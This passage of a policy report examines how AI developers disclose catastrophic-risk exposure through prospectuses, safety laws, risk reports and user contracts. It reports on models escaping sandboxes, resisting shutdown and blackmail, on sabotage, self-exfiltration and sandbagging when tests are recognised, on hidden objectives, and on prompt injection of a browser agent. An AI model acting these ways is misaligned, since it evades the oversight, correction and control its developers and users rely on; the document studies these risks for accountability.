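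| Copyright settlement | $1.5bn | The share that insurers paid |
| Indemnities | Some have no cap | The number of contracts and the losses they cover |
| Insurance for AI liability | None reported | The limit, retention and main exclusions |
| Catastrophic loss | None reported | Scenarios, probabilities and a range of losses |

The computing figures are the most detailed. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by TheZvi, listed commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, plus up to $86 billion to two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda. Hindustan Times quoted another commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, under agreements extending into 2029. Together these come to as much as $458.5 billion, so they probably account for nearly all of the Journal's total of about $450 billion. Investors could use these figures to estimate how quickly the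 company would run short of cash if its customers left.

Investors cannot calculate how much a developer would lose in a catastrophe. Anthropic warned them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. According to National Law Review, it also told them that its insurance might not cover liability for misuse, for its models' own behavior or for their use in high-risk settings, and that this could leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses". One reader could take "significant" to mean $1 billion and another $500 billion.

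The missing safe harbor may explain why a company would leave out a loss estimate, but not why Anthropic would leave out its insurance limit, which is a fact in a contract and requires no forecast. Many companies keep their limits secret because they fear plaintiffs will demand the full amount. That reason is weaker for a company that has already told plaintiffs it holds $131.7 billion.

Uncapped indemnities are harder to quantify because they have no maximum cost. Anthropic could still report how many customers have them and whether they cover only copyright claims or also physical damage and lost business. The scope matters because an uncapped indemnity limited to copyright adds little to the risk of catastrophic losses, while one that covers a hospital network's losses after an agent fails could add a great deal.

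Anthropic was more specific about what its models have already done. Bloomberg Law quotes a passage on models granting themselves permissions and "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", which means getting out of the isolated environments where developers test them. CBS News quotes another in which the company warned that models could "resist shutdown" and use blackmail to stay in operation. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic also cited recent cybersecurity incidents and the state-sponsored hacking campaign of September 2025. Sellers adds that the company disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission.

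This is roughly what the Facebook and Unisys cases would lead a careful lawyer to write. Investors learn that models have escaped restrictions, which is relevant to how often failures occur. But they can't tell how many tests were run, how many escapes occurred, or how much damage the worst escape could have done, so they can't use the incidents to estimate a frequency or a tail index.

### How other developers compare

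SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, Boston 25 News reported. That is about 15% of the document, compared with 28% of Anthropic's, although SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites. Page counts are a crude measure, but John Campbell and colleagues found in a 2014 study of annual reports that companies facing more risk write more about it.

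SpaceX's investors are also exposed to the risks of Anthropic's models. At full capacity, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $37 billion a year, and it named SpaceX as one of the customers it depends on for much of its revenue. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster and Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX would lose a very large customer. An investor who sold Anthropic's shares and bought SpaceX's would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Alphabet's shareholders have a similar exposure, since Google both supplies Anthropic and owns shares in it.

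Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have no new prospectus, so their investors rely mainly on annual reports. In their reports for 2024, they treated AI mostly as a source of legal liability, regulation, reputational damage and spending that might not pay off. Their size partly explains the milder tone. A $100 billion loss would exceed the entire value of a $50 billion company, but would be only 2.5% of the value of a $4 trillion one. Because materiality is relative to the company, the law can require less detail about a given disaster from larger developers, even though they could pay more towards the damage.

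OpenAI has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Under SEC policy, a company must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, so OpenAI could keep the draft private for as long as it delays its listing. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the draft gives an insurance limit or a loss estimate that Anthropic left out.

### Candor or legal protection

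Anthropic's warnings are unusually blunt for a company selling shares. According to NDTV Profit, it conceded that AI progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that its safety systems may be out of date or switched off by mistake. Chakravorti notes that it also told investors its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". It even disclosed that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the company's worst possible accident, which suggests it was not trying only to reassure buyers.

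TheZvi thought Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" in the same document. He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it mostly treated controlling AI systems as an ordinary engineering problem. People at Anthropic have given stronger warnings elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet, Boston 25 News reported. In the same month, an Anthropic researcher gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the odds of human extinction from AI, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

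Some of the softening comes from the SEC's disclosure rules. The State of AI, a website, predicted before the filing that the company's lawyers would translate catastrophe into regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Item 105 more or less requires that translation, because companies must explain how a risk affects them. Anthropic was following that rule when it wrote that an accident involving any developer's AI could lead to regulation that hurt Anthropic's business.

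Lawsuits also give developers a reason to warn broadly without publishing estimates. If the share price collapses after a disaster, shareholders will argue that Anthropic warned them too little, and the 93 pages of warnings are a strong defense. Victims will argue that the company foresaw the danger and released the model anyway, and they could cite any of those warnings as evidence. A broad warning protects the company well against shareholders and helps victims only modestly. A published estimate of a 0.1% annual chance of a $500 billion loss would give victims' lawyers a specific figure to show a jury.

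The warnings can be sincere and still take the form that best protects the company. One test of how much a passage informs investors is whether a rival with worse safeguards could have signed it unchanged. Any frontier developer could have signed the sentence about existential risk. The passages about Anthropic's own cash, contracts and incidents help investors compare it with competitors because no other company could have signed them.

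Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Delaware law also requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served those people. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reporting on this has described effort more than results, and he proposes that it file a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to third parties.

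He would draw partly on a register of 103 AI risks that he built with the charity Oxfam. Its examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying too much on AI. The register records harms that have already happened, so it would miss a catastrophe with no precedent. A statement that covered unlikely but extreme losses would also need to give the gross loss and the loss borne by others. Enforcement would be limited in any case, because only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, which excludes victims who own no shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

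### Why the share price doesn't show that investors priced the tail

Investors ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic had on offer, according to Bloomberg Law. The company sold the shares at $83 each, and they opened 34% higher, at $111.50. The strong demand and higher price don't establish that investors had weighed 93 pages of warnings and found the risk acceptable. Investors in a popular offering often order more shares than they want because they expect to receive only some of them, and a high price can reflect many things besides a low risk of disaster.

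The risk factors don't seem to have changed the valuation much. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported on September 6, seven weeks before the filing became public, that traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60% chance of a first-day value of $2 trillion or more. The company was worth around $2 trillion on its first day. By contrast, TheZvi estimated from prediction markets that disappointing third-quarter revenue had cut Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. We can't tell from the price alone whether investors ignored the catastrophe warnings or had already taken the danger into account, since Amodei has talked about it in public for years.

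A standard valuation formula shows why. Suppose shareholders expect a company to generate cash *C* next year, growing at a rate *g*, and they require a return *r*. Let *h* be the annual chance of a disaster that wipes them out. The company is then worth roughly:

*V* = *C*/(*r* − *g* + *h*)

With cash flow of $60 billion, a required return of 10%, growth of 6% and no chance of disaster, the company is worth $1.5 trillion. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a disaster that wipes it out lowers that by 2.4%, or about $37 billion. If investors also raise their growth forecast from 6% to 6.1%, the value returns to $1.5 trillion. An observer who sees only the price cannot separate the disaster risk, *h*, from the growth rate, *g*. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, according to TheZvi, so investors could easily disagree about its long-run growth by far more than a tenth of a percentage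 point. The first-day jump added about half a trillion dollars, nearly 14 times the effect of the disaster risk in this example.

Even if observers could measure *h*, they would learn only how often shareholders lose everything, not how much other people lose. If two otherwise identical developers each have a 0.1% annual chance of causing an accident that wipes out their shareholders, their shares have the same price even if one developer's accident would cost $200 billion and the other's $20 trillion.

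Extinction risk is even harder to detect in a share price, because extinction would make every security worthless to its owner. The risk would add the same amount to *h* for Anthropic as for a railway, so an investor who fears it gains nothing by moving money from one to the other. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that such fears would instead raise interest rates, because people who expected the world to end soon would save less and borrowers would have to offer them more.

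Large index funds are a partial exception. If an accident made the shares of a developer worth $1.5 trillion worthless, a fund that owned 5% of every listed company would lose $75 billion. It would lose another $5 billion for every $100 billion of damage to the other companies it owned. Such a fund has a financial reason to ask about the gross loss, unlike an investor who owns only the developer's shares. Its managers would still have trouble acting on the answer, because they usually have to hold whatever is in the index.

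Public shareholders couldn't easily outvote Anthropic's co-founders, who control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share. An independent trust can also choose a majority of the board. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the risk Anthropic describes is "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". Public shareholders who agree with him can sell their shares, but they have little power to make the company slow down.

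### Whether specific warnings inform investors more

The accounting study *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. The researchers measured specificity with software that counted how often companies named people, places, organizations, dates, percentages or sums of money in their risk factors, relative to the total number of words.

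By that measure, Anthropic's passage about SpaceXAI is highly specific, because it gives the supplier's name, the total, the monthly payment and the year the terms end. The warning about existential risk would score zero because it contains no name, date or amount.

Prospectuses show a similar pattern. Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg found in 2010 that when a prospectus contained more information that was neither standard for its industry nor copied from recent offerings, the offer price was more accurate and the first-day jump smaller. Anthropic's 34% jump is only weak evidence that its prospectus gave investors little information, because it is a single offering and companies often set a low price to make sure that the shares sell.

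Risk factors may also have become less useful over time. Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang reported in 2019 that investors reacted less to new warnings about companies' access to money after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. One plausible reason is that companies fearing lawsuits began to warn about almost everything, which made each warning less informative. If so, a developer that adds pages about catastrophe without adding facts could make the important facts harder to find.

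These studies have a limitation for catastrophic risk. Researchers can check a warning about debt against later defaults at thousands of companies, but they have no AI catastrophes to check a loss estimate against. A specific number can also be wrong. A developer that reported a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $4.5 billion without mentioning the tail index of 2 behind that estimate would score well on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure but could badly mislead its investors.

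A useful risk factor would combine specific amounts with the assumptions behind them. For example, a developer might describe a week-long failure of a national payment system that costs $40 billion, and assume that courts would hold it responsible for a quarter of the loss. It would then report that its insurers would pay $0.3 billion, it would pay $9.7 billion, and others would bear the remaining $30 billion. Investors who thought courts would hold the developer responsible for half could change that assumption and calculate that it would pay $19.7 billion.

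Anthropic will have more legal room to forecast this scenario in its annual reports, because the safe harbor for forecasts covers companies that are already public. The safe harbor doesn't cover financial statements. ASC 450 allows the company to describe the scenario in the notes to its accounts, but it would be safer from lawsuits if it put the forecast in the risk factors or management's discussion.

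## What developers tell regulators and the public

AI safety laws cover the harm to outsiders that securities law mostly leaves out. California and the European Union already require developers to report on catastrophic risk, and New York will from January 1, 2027. None of the three requires developers to disclose how much of the damage from a disaster they could pay for, and only the European rules call for an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

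### Who receives what, and when

New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year and show officials unredacted safety plans, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and in March 2026 she signed a final version much closer to California's SB 53, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits both the audit requirement and the requirement to show officials unredacted plans. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and places the heaviest duties on the same large developers as California does.

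The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. According to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

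| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Recipients | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and DIGIT, a new state office | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| New models | Published summary of risk assessments | Published summary of risk assessments | Detailed report to the AI Office |
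| Internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | No separate summary |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

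Both states require large developers to publish a standing framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards and protect model weights. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could probably comply by reporting that its model stayed below a threshold, without revealing how close it came.

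The state penalties are tiny compared with the companies they apply to. A $1 million fine is less than 0.001% of the hypothetical developer's $130 billion. If the same developer had $60 billion in annual revenue, the EU could fine it up to $1.8 billion. Officials also have to learn of a violation before they can punish it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions.

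Developers in both states may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could plausibly redact how often attackers get past its safeguards, although readers need that figure to judge the risk.

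Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests. According to the text in AGORA, California will instead publish yearly figures on incidents, without company names, starting in January 2027. New York will start a year later.

### Which incidents developers must report

The state laws define four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

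The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these definitions leave out. It killed no one and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had also deceived the company to escape its controls. That deception rule could well have applied in this case.

Reports of near misses would supply some of the missing evidence on how often failures occur, even when nobody is hurt. For example, a developer might report no escapes from test environments one year and 200 the next. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed reports would receive their competitors' reports, and only governments would receive details of how companies train their models.

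Such an exchange could warn a developer about a flaw in a rival's model before the same flaw caused damage in its own. The public would not receive the information, however, and the proposed categories don't include insurance or capital.

### Probability, severity, assumptions and ability to pay

| Must the developer report | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability? | No | No | Yes, but a word is enough |
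| A severity? | No estimate, only risks above a fixed threshold | No estimate, only risks above a fixed threshold | Yes, but a word is enough |
| Its assumptions? | No | No | Yes, on several points |
| Its ability to pay? | No | No | No |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" but gives no minimum probability. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exception would give some protection to a developer that published an honest estimate that proved too low, but not against victims' lawsuits.

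Signatories to the EU Code estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They can use words or numbers. Samwald and colleagues give one example that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact in a matrix, and another that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

A regulator can compare a risk with the cost of a safeguard if the developer gives numerical ranges, but not if it only calls the probability "unlikely" and the damage "high". If a developer estimated the probability at 0.1–1% a year and the damage at €10–500 billion, the regulator could calculate an expected loss of between €10 million and €5 billion a year. The top of that range is 500 times the bottom, but the comparison would still be possible.

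The Code requires developers to disclose more about their assumptions. In its report on a model, a signatory has to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and compare the risk with and without safeguards. It also has to explain why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For example, a developer might write that its conclusion depends on nobody stealing the model's weights. The AI Office would then know to ask about security if it heard of a break-in.

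The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples give officials some protection against a summary that describes only the model's best behavior.

Most of this information goes to the AI Office in confidence. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive material. The public may therefore learn little more than it does under the state laws.

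The AI Office may also struggle to read everything it receives. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had expected about 5 to 15 companies to face these duties. They warned that the Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

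New York is the most likely place for a regulator to start asking who would pay for a catastrophe. Its law creates an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT naming their owners, offices and contacts. The law doesn't require them to disclose insurance or assets, but DIGIT can require more information in the statement and consider further reporting rules that would help safety and transparency.

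DIGIT could arguably use that power to require each developer to disclose its insurance limit, main exclusions and liquid assets. Its parent department already has staff who can interpret this information. A developer might object that these disclosures concern compensation for harm, not safety, and a court might agree. DIGIT could answer that a company with little to lose has less reason to be careful.

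### Where the laws stand

New York is going ahead with enforcement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Large developers must register by January 1 and will send DIGIT their summaries about internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review their frameworks. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul is also considering requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms.

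The federal government could still override the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

Both legislatures also planned for federal incident reporting. If a federal rule is at least as strict as the state's, state officials can let developers follow the federal rule instead. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California's law doesn't require developers to send them, so California might not learn about incidents if the federal agency kept the reports confidential.

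A developer that operates in the EU, California and New York may not need three separate safety plans. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. If most developers write a single framework for every regulator, the EU's stricter rules on assumptions could affect what Californians and New Yorkers read. But developers would have to publish the extra material, which neither state requires.

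### What developers publish

Developers had been publishing safety documents for years before these laws required them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report covers the danger from a developer's models more broadly and gives an overall judgment. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. The reports are meant to explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm, and the company's safeguards fit together.

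A report on a developer's overall exposure is closer to an insurer's statement than a system card is. A developer might release four models in a year that each pass their tests but together reach far more attackers than any one of them would. A series of system cards could easily leave out that increase.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A $10 billion disaster that injured nobody would be ten times California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic loss but far below OpenAI's. Before comparing two developers' ratings, a reader would have to check what each company was rating.

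Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and runs early-warning tests intended to show when a model is approaching one. In its February 2025 framework, Meta instead started with outcomes and considered whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a particular catastrophic scenario. This approach is closer to the causal models that insurers use, but Meta didn't attach a probability to each scenario.

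xAI set numerical limits in its risk management framework of August 2025. It aimed for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about subjects such as biological weapons. This is a measure of how well a safeguard works, and it could easily be mistaken for a measure of risk. If 5% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 differently worded requests would have a 64% chance of at least one answer. Whether that answer led to an attack would depend on the attacker's skill, materials and intentions.

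### Tracing a "very low" risk rating

The reasoning behind a verbal rating is easiest to follow in Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025, which preceded the regular risk reports. Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4, then one of its main models, might act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Possible routes included weakening safety research, planting hidden flaws in code and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

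That conclusion depended on a separate analysis of each route and on two general claims in which Anthropic said it was moderately confident. The table simplifies the argument and lists conditions that would undermine it.

| Claim | Main support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent dangerous goals | Its behavior in tests and ordinary use | It behaves well because it recognizes tests |
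| It can't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection | Its limited abilities, including at reasoning it doesn't write down | Testers failed to bring out its full abilities |
| Safeguards would block the main routes | Monitoring, security and human review | Staff approve its work without checking it |

Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous goal and, if it does, a 2% chance of causing serious damage without being stopped. The combined risk is 0.1%. If the first figure were 50%, the risk would be 1%. If the second were 50%, the risk would be 2.5%. If both were 50%, the risk would be 25%, which is too high to call very low.

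Either claim can therefore be badly wrong without causing a high risk, as long as the other holds. The argument's most dangerous assumption is that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test, because both claims depend on it. A model that could tell when researchers were testing it might hide a dangerous goal in one test and underperform in another, and so look both harmless and incapable.

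Some evidence casts doubt on this assumption. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model rated the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model's ability to recognize a test removes one reason to trust its good behavior, though it doesn't mean the model will cheat.

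*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or training data, did not. This is evidence that developers who can inspect their own models closely can detect hidden goals, although a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

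Readers of the pilot report could follow its argument and disagree with particular steps, which they couldn't do with a bare rating. But they couldn't tell whether "very low" meant a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, or how much damage Anthropic had in mind. A developer's insurer would need both figures to set a premium.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The burden of proof is on the operator rather than the regulator.

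*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, and that capable AI advisers consider it safe. Anthropic's pilot combined the first three. As models become more capable, the argument from inability weakens and developers have to rely more on the others, which are harder to test.

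A safety case could also show how a developer's loss estimate depends on its safeguards. Suppose the hypothetical developer argues that monitoring stops 99 of every 100 attacks, and therefore estimates one successful attack in 1,000 years. If monitoring stops only 90 of every 100, ten times as many attacks succeed, and the return period falls to 100 years. An insurer could use the safety case to decide what to inspect, and a regulator could require the developer to update its loss estimate whenever the argument changed.

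The format's weakness is that developers write the argument themselves and choose which objections to include. A long document with many supporting claims can look stronger than it is, particularly if several of the claims depend on the same test.

### How well developers report their evidence

Several researchers have proposed standards for these documents. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, including Luca Righetti, published one called STREAM in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its criteria fall into six groups:

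- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the testers built and scored it
- how hard they tried to get the model's best performance
- how the model performed
- what human or other baseline they compared it with
- how they interpreted the results

These criteria would expose some common gaps. If a developer reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test, readers can't judge the danger without knowing that experts score, say, 30%. They also need to know whether the model had search tools and several attempts, because a real attacker might have both. STREAM comes with a three-page template, so following it should take little work compared with running the tests. It covers only individual tests, so a developer that met every criterion would still need a causal model to estimate a loss from its results.

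The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers had also revised the criteria and changed some of the companies they scored.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
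|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

IBM's lead shows that a company can disclose far more than most frontier developers do, though IBM's models are less capable and its secrets may be less valuable to competitors. The index measures how much companies disclose rather than how much risk they pose, so a developer could gain points by publishing an alarming test result.

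### Ratings or numbers

Developers have reasonable grounds for preferring capability thresholds to risk estimates. Before release, they can test whether a model solves a virology problem, but not how many people want to start an epidemic. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) makes a similar argument. It describes risk estimates as a more principled basis for decisions but too unreliable to depend on. It recommends that developers use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

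Thresholds are sensible for deciding when to add a safeguard, but less so for reporting exposure, because they don't reflect how many people use a model. Suppose one user in 10 million would attempt a biological attack. If a developer gives a model to 1,000 vetted researchers, the expected number of attackers is 0.0001, even before allowing for the vetting. If it releases the same model to 500 million people, the expected number is 50, although the model crosses the same threshold in both cases.

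A threshold doesn't show how the risk changes after a model crosses it. Two models might both be rated "High" even if one helps novices with a single step of an attack and the other helps with nearly all of it.

Verbal estimates of risk can mean very different odds to different people. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed on the wording.

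The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to make its probability terms clear by defining them numerically. It uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 10% or less and "exceptionally unlikely" for 1% or less. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people still interpreted the panel's terms inconsistently, and that adding the numbers beside the words helped.

The panel's scale would be too coarse for AI catastrophes. It would label both a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-a-million annual chance "exceptionally unlikely", although the expected cost of a $500 billion loss would be $5 billion a year at the higher probability and $500,000 at the lower. Developers that want to keep verbal ratings could print a frequency band, like those Jackson and colleagues describe, next to each word and name the assumption that would move the risk from one end of the band to the other. Regulators could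 then compare one developer's "very low" with another's and see when either had changed.

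## What developers tell users and customers

Few users of an AI model will ever read its system card. Most see only a short notice under the chat box and a contract they accept when they sign up. In its notice, OpenAI has told users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Anthropic's notice for Claude is similar, and neither mentions cyberattacks or epidemics. Leaving them out is arguably reasonable, because a user can check an answer but can't stop a stranger from using the same model to plan an attack.

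### Whose risk a warning can reduce

Some losses fall on the person using the model. For example, an agent with access to a woman's bank account could send $5,000 to a fraudster. A warning beforehand might persuade her to set a $200 spending limit. She wouldn't need to know how likely fraud was, because the limit would cap her loss.

Warnings do much less to reduce the risk to other people. In the earlier example, 50 of a model's 500 million users would attempt a biological attack. If a warning persuaded a million cautious users to leave, the 50 would probably all stay. If each of the million had been paying $20 a month, the developer would lose $240 million a year, or 0.4% of annual revenue of $60 billion.

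A catastrophic risk can also look trivial when stated as one user's chance of dying. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people worldwide. Expected deaths rise by 2,500 a year, but an average person's annual chance of dying rises by only about 1 in 3.2 million. A notice that gave only the personal figure would be accurate but leave out most of the harm.

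Customers can use information about extreme risks to choose a supplier, restrict their agents or decide how much insurance to buy. Bloomberg Law recommends testing and human oversight. Older insurance exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, may rule out cover for AI losses even if the policy never mentions AI, so businesses that buy insurance have reason to check them. Bloomberg Law suggests asking for a carve-back, an exception that restores cover for specified claims. Users would mostly have to act together to reduce the danger to other people, for example by pressing for regulation.

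### What product pages disclose

Developers have already given users some useful numbers about the risks to users themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic began testing a browser extension that let Claude operate websites. It reported that hidden instructions in web pages and emails hijacked the agent in 23.6% of its test attacks without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic also blocked the extension from financial sites. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had advised users of the new ChatGPT agent to give it only the access each task required.

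Anthropic's testers were attacking the agent on purpose, so 11.2% is not the chance that a user's own session will go wrong. Users still learn what the hazard is and how much the safeguards help. The same companies discuss weapons and loss of control mainly in technical reports and, in Anthropic's case, a prospectus.

Advertising can undermine even a clear notice. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the company has run advertisements that promote ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm and managing health care but don't disclose that it can be wrong.

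### Liability caps and indemnities

After a loss, the contract matters more than the notice. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals, effective January 1, include arbitration provisions. Separate terms apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the past 12 months, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks contract terms. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also set a minimum cap of $100 but counted only six months of payments.

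In their standard business terms of 2025, both companies limited their liability for most claims to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Both also promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Some contracts include indemnities without a cap, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

The table applies 12-month caps to hypothetical customers. It assumes that courts enforce the caps and that the developer would otherwise owe the whole loss.

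| Customer | Loss | Developer pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | $10,000 | $100 | $9,900 |
| Subscriber paying $20 a month | $10,000 | $240 | $9,760 |
| Hospital network paying $2m a year | $300m | $2m | $298m |
| Same network, with an uncapped indemnity for the loss | $300m | $300m | $0 |

Small liability caps can shift large losses from a developer to its users. Suppose a developer with $130 billion releases a product with a flaw that costs ten million users $10,000 each, or $100 billion in total, and nine million of them use the free version. The caps limit what the developer owes to $1.14 billion. Users bear the other $98.86 billion, even though the developer could have paid all of it.

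Customers may also have to indemnify the developer. TechRadar's *Your brilliant ChatGPT idea could leave you with an eye-watering legal bill* warned in 2023 that OpenAI's terms made users liable for claims, losses and legal fees. OpenAI later limited that duty to businesses and organizations. A five-person software company could therefore promise to cover the losses of a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could pay only as much as its own assets and insurance allowed.

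Birhane (2026), who examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint, notes that people generally don't understand such agreements well. Courts can also refuse to enforce terms they find unconscionable. Florida calls OpenAI's practices unconscionable partly because consumers must accept its terms or go without the service. Liability caps also don't bind people who never agreed to them, so the family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack could sue for the full loss.

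### The duty to warn

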